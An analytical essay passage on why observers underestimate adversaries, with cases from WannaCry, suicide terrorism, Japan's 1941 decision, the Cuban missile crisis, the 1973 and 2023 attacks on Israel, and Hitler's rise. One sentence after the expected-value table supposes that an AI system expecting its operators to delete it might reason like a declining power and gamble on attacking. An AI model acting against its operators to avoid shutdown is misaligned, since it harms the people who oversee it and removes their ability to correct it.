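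The belief that lethal outbreaks stay small now looks even weaker. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that a related species, Bundibugyo virus, had caused 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by December 2, 2026, and that transmission was still high. The virus kills about half of confirmed patients and has no licensed vaccine or treatment, according to WHO's research priorities for the outbreak. Armed conflict and displacement have hampered the response.

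### WannaCry

A badly made computer worm can do most of its damage before anyone discovers its flaws. WannaCry, which began spreading on May 12, 2017, encrypted the files on infected Windows computers and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. It spread through a security hole that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

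WannaCry failed as extortion. The attackers gave victims only three bitcoin addresses, so they had no reliable way to tell who had paid, and word soon spread that paying was useless. They collected roughly $140,000. The program also tried to contact a meaningless web address before doing anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address within hours and registered it for about $10, not knowing at first that this would stop the worm.

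By then WannaCry had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts and led hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. In 2018 the Department of Health put the cost to the health service at £92 million, of which about £72 million went on restoring systems and data in the weeks after the worm had stopped spreading.

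Cipolla would have classed the attackers as bandits "with overtones of stupidity", his term for people who gain much less than their victims lose. Their gain is no guide to the damage, since the British health service alone lost several hundred times what they made worldwide.

The built-in flaw prevented a great deal of harm, because the worm was still spreading quickly when Hutchins triggered it. In the formula, *h* suddenly became very large. But he triggered it because he was examining the program closely, which people who had dismissed it as amateurish would have had little reason to do. Computers that lacked the fix also remained vulnerable. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at factories belonging to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips.

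### Attackers who die in the attack

A suicide bomber is an extreme case of a self-destructive adversary and can attack only once. Political scientist Robert Pape's *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003) lists 188 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001. They made up 3% of terrorist attacks in those years but caused 48% of the deaths, excluding September 11. Taken at face value, these shares mean that the average suicide attack killed about 30 times as many people as the average attack of another kind.

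Pape argues that willingness to die makes an attacker more capable. Such an attacker needs no escape route, can get close to a guarded target, and can choose when to set off the bomb or move if the crowd is elsewhere. Because his death is part of how the method works, accepting more harm to himself lets him do more harm to others, which is the opposite of what people assume when they dismiss a self-destructive adversary.

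Both of Pape's shares are too large because he counted domestic attacks among the suicide attacks but not in the worldwide totals. He took the totals from the US State Department, whose statistics covered international terrorism, while his own list included domestic attacks such as those of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. The Global Terrorism Database, which includes domestic attacks, records tens of thousands of attacks for the same period, and on that basis suicide attacks caused a far smaller share of deaths. They were still several times as deadly as other attacks on average. Some of that difference may reflect the choice of target, since a group willing to sacrifice a member will presumably pick a target that seems worth it.

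Other critics dispute Pape's claims about why groups use suicide attacks and whether they work. Scott Ashworth, Joshua Clinton and colleagues, in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), objected that Pape had studied only cases where suicide terrorism occurred, so he had no comparison cases to show what causes it. Pape also judged that about half of the suicide campaigns were followed by significant concessions, but Abrahms replied that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted just three countries. These are serious problems for Pape's theory, but they don't affect the narrower finding that attackers who die tend to kill more people.

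A suicide bombing kills the bomber, but the adversary is usually the group that sent the bomber, and the death doesn't limit that group much if recruits keep coming. Hezbollah, which emerged in Lebanon in the early 1980s and was linked to some of the first modern suicide bombings, still exists. The bomber's death does limit the harm in one respect, because the group loses a trained and willing member. This may be one reason why groups use the method for only a small minority of their attacks.

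### Ruin as a bargaining tool

An adversary may also gain from seeming ready to destroy itself, even if it never does. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that being plainly rational can be a disadvantage in a conflict, because a rational opponent's threat to start a war that would ruin both sides is hard to believe.

Schelling imagined two people chained together at the edge of a cliff, where whoever gives in first loses a prize to the other. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but one of them can dance closer and closer to the edge, where he might slip and drag the other down. He only has to persuade the other person that he is willing to run the risk, not that he wants to die. If the other person thinks there is a 1% chance of an accident, and counts an accident as a loss of 1,000, his expected loss is 10,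 and he should give up any prize worth less than that to end the risk.

The dancer therefore has power over the other person because he is in danger of ruin himself, so pointing out that a fall would be suicide for him does not answer the threat. The tactic depends on the chain, since a man dancing alone at the edge threatens only himself. Not everyone who takes such risks is bluffing. Some governments have gone to war knowing that they would probably be ruined, as Japan's arguably did in 1941.

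According to *The Ends of Power* (1978), a memoir by his chief of staff H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons, and he called this the "Madman Theory". In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert and had bombers carrying nuclear weapons fly towards the Soviet Union, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), by Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, found that the alert failed to win the help Nixon wanted. It was also dangerous, because the officers carrying it out didn't know its purpose and could easily have misjudged how far to go.

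Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), compared Adolf Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. She argues that a leader can gain from seeming extreme about one issue, because others may believe his threats on that issue and still expect him to be satisfied if he gets his way. But a leader who seems mad in general has trouble making any promise believable, so others have little reason to make concessions to him. Schelling had already made the underlying point that a threat works only if the target expects to be spared for complying.

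McManus then tested the theory statistically in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. The reputation made it harder for them to deter challenges. Once a crisis had begun, it sometimes hurt them and, under certain conditions, may have helped. The data can't fully separate the effects of seeming mad from those of the behaviour that earned the reputation, and leaders rarely get such a reputation by chance. But if McManus is right, a leader who seems ready to accept ruin may win an occasional confrontation but also have to face more of them.

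## Whether fear of ruin holds an attacker back

Very few leaders want to ruin their own country, but the prospect of ruin does not always stop them from attacking someone much stronger. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in December 1941 even though several of them expected to lose a long war. American officials had relied on them to foresee this and avoid such a war.

### Japan's decision in 1941

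Japan faced terrible odds in a war with the United States. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record writes in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009) that the United States had ten times Japan's industrial capacity. Japan's forces could not reach the American mainland, whereas American bombers would in time be able to reach Japan. The Japanese army had also been fighting in China for four years and had lost 180,000 men there.

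Japan depended on the United States for about 80% of its oil. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in response, so that Japanese importers needed a licence for every purchase. He meant to let some oil through, and called the freeze a "noose around Japan's neck", to be tugged now and then. He had predicted since 1940 that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Indies. But officials led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, refused every application, and the freeze became a total embargo. Roosevelt discovered this in August and let it stand.

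Acheson later recalled the feeling that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought that the Japanese, however wicked, had too much "good sense" to fight the Americans.

They were right about the disaster, and some of Japan's own commanders agreed with them. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had spent years in the United States, warned in October 1940 that a war would end with Tokyo burnt to the ground three times over. He told the prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in the second or third year. Two months before the raid on Pearl Harbor, which he had already designed, he still said that Japan must not start a war with so little chance of success. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet had oil for only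 a year and a half of war. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, Nagano doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time and advised reaching an agreement with the Americans.

Japan's leaders overcame these doubts because they believed that waiting would be worse. Japan had 70% of America's naval tonnage in 1941, and its planners correctly predicted that American shipbuilding would cut this to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Officials expected the oil reserves to run out by mid-1942 even with strict rationing at home. Hideki Tojo, the general who became prime minister in October, feared that Japan would be a third-class nation within two or three years if it "just sat tight". The Americans would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China as well as Indochina, which meant giving up most of what it had fought for since 1937. By September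 Nagano was arguing that Japan faced national ruin whether it fought or gave in, and so must fight.

Japan's leaders also saw a way they might escape ruin. Japan was weak in the long run but strong locally, with ten aircraft carriers in the Pacific against three American ones. They planned to seize South-East Asia, fortify the islands and make the Americans fight for each one until they tired of the war. A paper for the conference of September 6 said that Japan could hardly expect the United States to surrender, but that Japanese successes or the fall of Britain might bring "a great change in American public opinion".

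The story was wrong. By 1945 American bombing had burned most of Japan's large cities, and American troops went on to occupy the country for almost seven years. Acheson's forecast was accurate, but that did not save the more than 100,000 American servicemen who died in the war with Japan.

### Whether the decision was irrational

Many historians have called Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 mad or close to it. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the standard history of the US Navy in World War II, called it "a strategic imbecility". The French political theorist Raymond Aron thought it senseless, because Japan could avoid defeat only if the Americans proved too lazy or cowardly to win.

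The political scientist Scott Sagan disagrees. In a passage that Record quotes, Sagan describes "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" and considers the choice rational in the usual academic sense, because the leaders consciously sought the best result by a consistent set of values. Record thinks arguing about rationality is a mistake. He attributes the decision to national pride and the threat of economic destruction, and finds it understandable but not excusable.

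These positions are closer than they sound, because Sagan asks whether the choice followed from what the leaders believed and wanted, while the critics mostly ask whether those beliefs were sound. Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote a classic study of the warnings before Pearl Harbor, offers support for both sides. She called Japan's expectation that the Americans would settle after a short struggle "most unreal", but she also thought that the fear of losing status or abandoning national goals had forced the decision.

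Japan's beliefs about war with the United States were certainly poorly founded. The army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy, because it considered an American war the navy's responsibility, and the navy never said outright that it could not win. Rear Admiral Tasuku Nakazawa thought that Americans lacked unity and "regarded war as a form of sport". Mueller quotes the political scientist Warner Schilling's remark that Japan's leaders had a vague hope of a compromise peace, "nourished in their despair at the alternatives". This explanation is psychologically plausible, and it makes deterrence less reliable, since people who cannot bear the alternatives to a gamble may persuade themselves that their chances are better than they are.

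In *Japan 1941* (2013), a discussion published by the Carnegie Council, the historian Eri Hotta describes Japan's decision for war as less deliberate than Sagan does. Military chiefs put up a bold front to save face and to placate hot-headed junior officers. Civilian leaders went along with war preparations while persuading themselves that a diplomatic breakthrough would make the preparations unnecessary. They had no plan for ending the war and expected the Americans to come to them with an offer. If she is right, a government can get into a ruinous war that few of its members want, and asking what a sensible Japanese leader would do was the wrong way to predict what this group would do.

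Sagan also leaves out a third alternative, which was for Japan to attack only the British and Dutch colonies. Record doubts that Roosevelt could then have persuaded Congress to declare war, and points out that in August the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote. He says Japanese leaders seemed oblivious to this. That is a little unfair, because Morton shows that army planners liked the idea of taking Malaya first and bypassing the Philippines, then an American possession, precisely because it might delay American entry. The navy objected that American forces in the Philippines would be positioned across Japan's supply line. This was a reasonable operational worry, but it helped bring the United States into the war, and the United States was the one enemy Japan could not beat.

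Sagan seems right that the choice made sense to the people who made it. But whether we call it rational hardly matters to someone in Washington trying to predict it, since a leader can attack for coherent but foolish reasons.

### What Washington was doing

The Roosevelt administration was watching Japan closely and pressing it hard, while assuming that Japan would not fight back. It had broken Japan's most secret diplomatic code, was steadily tightening sanctions, and had moved the fleet from California to Hawaii and sent long-range bombers to the Philippines.

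That assumption made each measure look safer than it was. Yamamoto remarked that a fleet close enough to threaten Japan was also close enough for Japan to hit. A few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft destroyed most of the bombers while they were still on the ground. Contempt for Japan's strength made the misjudgment worse. Americans told one another that Japan's economy would shatter like a teacup, and both the army and the navy thought Pearl Harbor impregnable.

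Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, gave Washington better advice in November, when he warned that Japan might make "an all-out, do-or-die attempt, actually risking national hara kiri" to escape foreign pressure. Washington sent its Pacific commanders a war warning at the end of that month, so by then officials no longer believed that Japan would stay quiet. They mostly expected it to attack somewhere other than Pearl Harbor.

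Advocates of restraint can therefore cite this case too. Record thinks the United States could have delayed the war by accepting a temporary return to the position before July, with Japanese troops out of southern Indochina and oil shipments to Japan resumed. Japan's ambassador proposed such a deal, and the heads of the US Army and Navy favoured it because they wanted time to rearm. It might have worked for a while. But Japan's leaders had resolved on July 2, before the embargo, to prepare to conquer South-East Asia even at the risk of war with Britain and America, and Hotta rejects the claim that outsiders left Japan no choice. To prevent the war rather than just delay it, milder treatment would have had to change Japan's ambitions.

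### Mirror-imaging and the gamble of a declining power

American officials and Japanese admirals made similar estimates of how a long war would go, but the officials misjudged what Japanese leaders saw as the alternative. The officials assumed it was peace, as it was for Americans, when Japanese leaders in the autumn of 1941 expected a slow loss of empire and status if they did not fight. This kind of mirror-imaging is easy to miss because the observer can have all the military facts right.

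Japan's leaders made the same mistake about the Americans. They expected them to decide that distant islands were not worth the fighting needed to recapture them, and to negotiate peace. That might have been a fair guess about Americans in November 1941, but the attack on Pearl Harbor changed what they wanted.

A simple comparison shows why a declining power may prefer a bad gamble. Let *q* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *W* the value of success, *R* the value of being ruined and *S* the value of not attacking, all as the attacker sees them. Attacking looks better on average when

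**q × W + (1 − q) × R > S**

Suppose a government scores its present position at 100 and ruin at 0. It expects its position to fall to 10 if it keeps the peace, because sanctions are weakening it and its rivals are arming. It thinks a war now would give it a 15% chance of staying at 100, but a war in two years would give it only a 5% chance.

| Choice | Chance of success | Average result |
|---|---|---|
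| Keep the peace | – | 10 |
| Fight in two years | 5% | 5 |
| Fight now | 15% | 15 |

Fighting now is the best of the three options, although it leads to ruin 85% of the time. An outsider who assumed that peace would leave the government at 100 would compare 100 with 15 and feel perfectly safe.

Deterrence can still work in this example. If the government valued ruin at −20 instead of 0, fighting now would be worth −2 on average, less than the 10 it gets from peace. Making peace more attractive would also work, since war is no longer worthwhile at *S* = 20. Pressure that makes peace worse has the opposite effect, and if it also weakens the adversary year by year, as the embargo did, it gives the adversary a reason to attack sooner. The same reasoning applies to any actor with little to lose, which might include an AI system that expected its operators to delete it.

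Real people may gamble even when the averages are against it. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a hypothetical choice between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92% chose it. This is only suggestive, because a cabinet deciding on war is not much like a student answering a questionnaire. But it fits the discussions in Tokyo, where participants talked far more about what Japan would lose by yielding than about what it might gain by winning.

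### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships were carrying large quantities of weapons to Cuba. *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a CIA estimate dated September 19, concluded that the shipments were meant mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The estimate called installing nuclear missiles that could reach the United States "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". It said Soviet leaders evidently recognized that an offensive base might provoke the Americans to intervene and so defeat its own purpose.

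The first missiles had already arrived. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14.

Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He wrote that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles and that aerial photographs had repeatedly disproved reports from people on the ground. They therefore reasoned from the Soviet Union's caution in earlier crises and from American anger about Castro, which they assumed Moscow understood. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight reports, from more than a thousand, that pointed to missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have caused alarm, but none had arrived by September 19. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) dates the first credible one to September 21.

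Kent's main defence was that nobody can foresee a blunder. If an opponent's move looks suicidal and there is no hard evidence that it is coming, he wrote, "you will probably misestimate him every time". He claimed partial vindication because the analysts had judged the American reaction correctly and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had not. He also warned against always predicting the worst, because officials then either stop listening or panic.

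The prospect of ruin is a weak reason to ignore an adversary, because it doesn't deter opponents who don't see the danger, and those are the ones the observer most needs to know about.

Smith (2007) judges the analysts more harshly in *The Perils of Analysis*, a later article in the CIA's own journal. Smith argues that they knew they should look at the world through Soviet eyes, but in practice imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". Khrushchev had seen the risk of American intervention, but he calculated that once the missiles were ready to fire, fear of ruin would stop the Americans from acting.

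John McCone, the director of the CIA, had said since August that the Soviet Union would risk putting offensive missiles in Cuba. According to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*, the White House publicly warned on September 4 that such missiles would raise "the gravest issues", but Khrushchev had decided to send them months before. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) concludes that he changed his mind about the likely American response in September and early October, when the deployment was already under way.

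Putting missiles in Cuba did not ruin Khrushchev. He withdrew them in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. His colleagues ousted him in 1964, partly because of the affair, but Castro's government survived for decades. The analysts were wrong that Khrushchev wouldn't send the missiles, and arguably also wrong that sending them would defeat his purpose. The Americans came out of it as well as they did because they had kept flying over Cuba, and the estimate would have done far more harm if it had persuaded them to stop.

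### Egypt, 1973

Before October 1973, Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force on its bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis call this theory the Concept.

Israel had excellent evidence for this, including secret Egyptian documents and a spy, Ashraf Marwan, who had been President Nasser's son-in-law and worked for his successor, Anwar Sadat. Egypt had also lost the 1967 war within days, after Israeli aircraft destroyed most of its air force on the ground, so its leaders had good reason to fear another such defeat. The Concept accurately described what they had once thought, so it was not simple mirror-imaging.

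In the autumn of 1972, Sadat changed his mind and decided to fight for a more limited goal with the weapons he had. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, to force a diplomatic settlement. Egypt would only have to keep the Israeli air force away from the canal, not cripple it. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, 1973. The day before, Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low.

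The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry that followed, blamed the intelligence chiefs for holding to the Concept without re-examining it as conditions changed. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers had died. Egypt's losses were several times larger, and when the fighting stopped Israeli forces were west of the canal and had surrounded an Egyptian army. But Sadat got his negotiations, and Israel returned all of the Sinai peninsula under the 1979 peace treaty. Israeli analysts had correctly judged that Egypt could not win a general war, but they had not considered what it might gain from a limited war even if it lost.

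### Hamas, 2023

Israel's military has published parts of its inquiries into the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Three of the main findings repeat those of the Agranat Commission, according to the Center for Israel Education (2025): Israeli officials had underestimated the enemy's intentions and capabilities, missed warning signs and failed to prepare.

They believed Hamas was "pragmatic", cared about governing Gaza and wanted quiet, according to the military's summary, reported in Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). They also believed the eleven-day war of May 2021 had deterred it. Their policy was to improve living conditions in Gaza so that Hamas would have less reason to fight. In the formula's terms, Israel was trying to raise *S*, which is sensible if the adversary values what it is given.

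The inquiry found that Hamas had drawn the opposite lesson from the 2021 war and came out of it more confident and more capable. According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, the military had also failed to take seriously Hamas's open declarations that it meant to destroy Israel, and nobody had properly tried to ask "Where are we wrong?"

Israel had plenty of evidence to prompt that question. In 2022, military intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for breaking through the border defences and dismissed it as unrealistic (JNS, *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*). In the two days before the attack, Hamas fighters activated 45 Israeli SIM cards. The security service Shin Bet sent an alert about their phone networks at 3:03 on the morning of the attack, but its agents had discounted the SIM cards because a similar number had been activated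 a year earlier without any attack, according to Michigan Public's (2025) summary of the agency's inquiry. The belief that Hamas did not want a war led commanders not to take steps that night that might have thwarted the attack, according to Euronews (2025).

Israel did not ignore Hamas, just as Roosevelt did not ignore Japan. It had built a high-tech fence, kept up constant aerial surveillance and gone to war over rocket fire. But the belief that Hamas would not dare to launch a major attack weakened the containment. The military had designed the fence to cope with riots and small raids, then trusted the fence so much that it cut the number of troops behind it.

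The attackers killed 1,221 people, mostly civilians, and abducted 251. Arab News' *Israel army chief urges ‘systemic’ probe into Oct 7 attack* cites figures from Gaza's health ministry that Israel's response had killed at least 69,179 Palestinians by November 2025. Israel killed Yahya Sinwar and most of the other leaders behind the attack and destroyed much of Gaza, although Hamas survived and agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025. This comes closest to the ruin that Israeli officials had expected to deter Hamas, though most of it fell on people who had no say in the decision to attack.

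These findings need some caution because the military was investigating itself. Its conclusion that Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics" may be true, but it is also convenient for the officers who were deceived. An expert committee that reviewed the inquiries in 2025 found that military units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack, and that nobody had adequately investigated the handling of the captured plan (Israel National News). Israel had still not set up an independent state commission on the third anniversary of the attack (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

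### The record of nuclear deterrence

The Cold War is the best evidence that fear of ruin can hold an attacker back. The United States and the Soviet Union faced each other with nuclear weapons for 42 years, through crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East, and never went to war with each other. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of ruin very likely played some part in this.

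The Cuban crisis as a whole supports deterrence. Khrushchev gambled when he thought the risk was low, but he gave way when he saw it was high, less than two weeks after the Americans discovered the missiles. Saddam Hussein is another example. He had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, who could not respond in kind, but did not use them against American forces in 1991. Record, despite his criticism of deterrence in 1941, thinks the United States had effectively deterred Saddam and could have continued to do so.

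It is less clear how much the Cold War proves. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 66% chance of getting through 42 years without one. At 3% a year it would have had a 28% chance, and at 5% a 12% chance. So the record is strong evidence against a very high risk, but it is consistent with both a tiny risk and one that nobody should accept. Mueller has argued that the peace would have held without nuclear weapons, because both superpowers remembered the Second World War and were satisfied with most of what they had. If he is right, their restraint is a poor guide to how a dissatisfied state would behave.

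Nuclear weapons did not prevent smaller attacks either. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although many governments already believed that it had the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. The attackers assumed, correctly, that their opponents would not use nuclear weapons over the territory they were trying to take. Fear of ruin also does not prevent mistakes. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were incoming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, but a more frightened man might have told his superiors that the attack was real.

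### What separates the cases

The cases of Japan, the Soviet Union, Egypt and Hamas are famous because observers misjudged the adversary. This makes the errors look more obvious than they were, and the cases don't show how often such errors happen. They are still useful for comparing what the attackers had in mind.

None of the four clearly chose certain ruin. Japanese leaders hoped for a negotiated peace, Khrushchev expected the Americans to accept the missiles, Sadat planned a war small enough to survive losing, and Hamas seems to have hoped that its allies would join in. Observers were right that an all-out war would be suicidal, but each attacker was considering a particular plan and had a reason to think it would turn out differently. A full nuclear exchange leaves far less room for such reasons. The destruction would be almost certain and would come within hours, and neither side had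 to understand the other's culture to see that.

How leaders saw their prospects in peacetime mattered at least as much. For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders believed history was on their side, as Kennan had noticed, and could wait. Japan's leaders in 1941 thought every month made them weaker, and Sadat could see no way of recovering Sinai while things stayed quiet. An adversary who expects to gain by waiting needs little deterring, but it may be impossible to deter one who thinks time is running out. Outsiders are most likely to misjudge this, because they can count an adversary's ships or missiles but have to guess how it sees its own future.

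The *p* in the rule for responding therefore depends on more than how badly an attack would end for the attacker. It can be very low when ruin would be swift and obvious and peace is tolerable, as it was for Moscow and Washington. It is much higher when the attacker has a limited plan and thinks it is losing ground. Attackers who expect their opponent to dismiss them can also prepare openly, as Hamas and Sadat both did with exercises, phone tests and troop movements, and leave the other side to explain the signs away.

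## Whether repeated failure shows that an adversary is harmless

An adversary that has failed repeatedly may still succeed later. The Nazi Party in Germany and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both failed repeatedly and looked absurd to many observers before they succeeded. Repeated failure is the usual reason for calling an adversary incompetent, and so for thinking that it can't do much harm even if fear of ruin won't stop it. In one respect this is a better argument than the one from fear, because it is based on what the adversary has done rather than on a guess about what it wants.

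### The Nazi Party's failures

In November 1923 Adolf Hitler tried to seize power in Munich. Police fired on his marchers, and the attempt, known as the Beer Hall Putsch, collapsed within a day. A court convicted him of treason, but he was out of prison little more than a year after the putsch. In the national election of May 1928 his party won 2.6% of the vote and 12 seats in the Reichstag, the German parliament.

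The Depression made the Nazi Party a mass party. It won 107 Reichstag seats in September 1930 and 230 in July 1932, when it took 37.4% of the vote and became the largest party. Hitler still couldn't get into office. In April 1932 he lost the presidential election by 6 million votes to the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, an 84-year-old field marshal. In August he demanded full power as chancellor, and Hindenburg refused. In November the party lost two million votes and 34 seats, and Hindenburg refused him again.

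*What the Press Got Wrong About Hitler* (Ryback, 2025) describes how thoroughly journalists had dismissed him. Dorothy Thompson, a famous American reporter, went to interview Hitler in 1931 expecting to meet Germany's future dictator, but changed her mind within about 50 seconds, struck by his "startling insignificance". When reporters learned that he had once accepted a job as a small-town police commissioner to get German citizenship, a Berlin newspaper wrote that all Europe was laughing at him. After the November election, the *New York Times* correspondent Frederick Birchall called the July result Hitler's "high water mark", and the German ambassador in Washington told the State Department that Hitler had damaged himself "irreparably".

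Much of this was accurate. The party was tens of millions of marks in debt, its chief organizer, Gregor Strasser, resigned his posts in December, and Hitler told Joseph Goebbels that he was thinking of suicide. Birchall was also right about the votes, since the Nazis never won a larger share in a free national election. They got 44% in March 1933, but by then they were already arresting their opponents. Hitler could still become chancellor without more votes if Hindenburg appointed him, and Hindenburg did so on January 30, 1933, twelve weeks after the election that had seemed to end Hitler's chances.

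### How looking harmless helped Hitler into office

The conservatives around Hindenburg wanted an authoritarian government but had few voters of their own, while Hitler had many. According to a review of three histories in The New York Review of Books, the Nazis' imminent decline did more than their earlier rise to bring the two sides together. Peter Fritzsche, one of the historians reviewed, argues that the conservatives couldn't risk letting Hitler ruin his party, because they would then have no popular support against the left. Many Germans also thought that a weaker Nazi movement would have to work within the system.

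Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, also had a personal motive. He wanted revenge on General Kurt von Schleicher, who had replaced him in December. On January 4 a pro-Nazi banker, Kurt von Schröder, brought Papen and Hitler together at his house in Cologne. They reached no agreement, but Schröder raised the limit on the Nazi Party's borrowing. Papen kept negotiating and eventually agreed that Hitler should be chancellor.

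Franz von Papen thought he had made Hitler's appointment as chancellor safe by giving conservatives nine places in the cabinet and the Nazis three, including Hitler's own. In *Wait Calmly*, an essay for the German weekly *Die Zeit*, Ullrich (2017) quotes Papen telling critics that within two months the conservatives would have pushed Hitler so far into the corner "that he'll squeal". The New York Review of Books attributes the sentiment to Papen and his ally Alfred Hugenberg, a newspaper owner who led a right-wing nationalist party. The wording comes from Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative who had argued against the deal, so it may be sharper than what Papen said.

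Ullrich shows that people with no stake in the deal made the same misjudgment. The diplomat and diarist Harry Kessler thought Hitler was now bound "hand and foot" to a government that would soon fall. Kurt Schumacher, a Social Democrat in the Reichstag, called him a "decoration piece" in what was really Hugenberg's cabinet. The journalist Sebastian Haffner felt "icy horror" at the news, but by evening he and his father agreed that the government could do a lot of damage and would not last. Theodor Wolff, a liberal editor, expected the government to ban the Communist Party and restrict the press, but believed there was a "border that violence would not cross". The *New York Times* reported that the cabinet was generally seen as an ingenious trick for keeping Hitler under control, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler zum Reichskanzler ernannt* (1933).

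Counting ministers was misleading because some of them controlled police forces. Wilhelm Frick, a Nazi, became national interior minister, and Hermann Göring became interior minister of Prussia, the state where nearly three fifths of Germans lived. In late February the government deputized about 50,000 men as auxiliary police, many of them Nazi storm troopers. After a fire at the Reichstag, the government took powers to imprison people without trial and to remove state governments. On March 23 parliament passed a law that let the cabinet make laws on its own. Hitler had become a dictator in less than eight weeks, before Papen's two months were up, as Ryback recounts in *53 Days* (2026). Hugenberg's party dissolved itself that June. A year later Hitler had Schleicher and Strasser murdered, and Papen spent several days under house arrest.

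The conservatives meant to contain Hitler, not ignore him, but they relied on his being weak and then gave his party control of the police, which any serious containment would have needed. In *Arnold Brecht on Paul von Hindenburg, Franz von Papen*, an extract from his memoirs, the former senior official Brecht (1967) judges that moving to the right to take support away from the Nazis was "neither stupid nor rash" as an idea, and blames amateurish execution. That seems too kind to the final version of the plan. In 1930 Hitler had told Germany's Supreme Court that he would use democratic means to destroy the republic, and his partners treated such statements as rhetoric.

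The Communists made a different mistake: they expected Hitler to wear himself out. People often sum up their attitude with the slogan "After Hitler, our turn", the title of a 2021 episode of the podcast *The History of the Twentieth Century*. Writers usually quote the slogan without a speaker or a date, so statements by particular Communists are better evidence. Hermann Remmele, one of the party's leaders, told the Reichstag in October 1931 that the fascists would be finished sooner than any other government. A month earlier, an internal party journal had called a coalition led by Social Democrats "a thousand times worse than an open fascist dictatorship" that a united working class was ready to fight. *Fascism in Germany* (Blick, 1975), a history hostile to the party's leaders, reproduces the journal passage.

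This belief gave the Communists little reason to work with the Social Democrats, whom they called "social fascists". In November 1932 the two parties together won about 37% of the vote, against 33% for the Nazis. The Communists called a general strike on the day Hitler took office, but with 6 million people out of work, few wanted to join it. The exiled Russian revolutionary Trotsky had warned in December 1931 that a fascist victory would mean the physical destruction of the German party. Police arrested its leader, Ernst Thälmann, in March 1933, and the SS shot him at Buchenwald in 1944. Hitler's rule did end, as the Communists had predicted, but only after twelve years and a world war, and they then took power in East Germany under Soviet occupation.

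### Whether the people who wrote Hitler off were wrong

In JTA's interview *A historian describes the lessons learned*, Ryback said the Nazi movement would have been "spent" if Schleicher had stayed in office for another six months. The historian Dan Diner similarly notes in a DW report that the economy was improving in the autumn of 1932 while the Nazis were declining. They may be right, but the Nazis were still the largest party, and in a mid-January election in the small state of Lippe they won back half the votes they had lost there. Six months was also a long time for a chancellor to stay in office, since Germany had gone through three in the previous eight months.

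If Ryback is right, the journalists judged Hitler's own prospects reasonably well but wrongly assumed that nobody powerful would rescue him. That was an easy mistake to make. Ziemann and Rossol (2023), in *Ausnahmerecht, gewalt und selbstgleichschaltung*, stress that even after Hitler's appointment, it was still quite uncertain how long the Nazis would stay in power.

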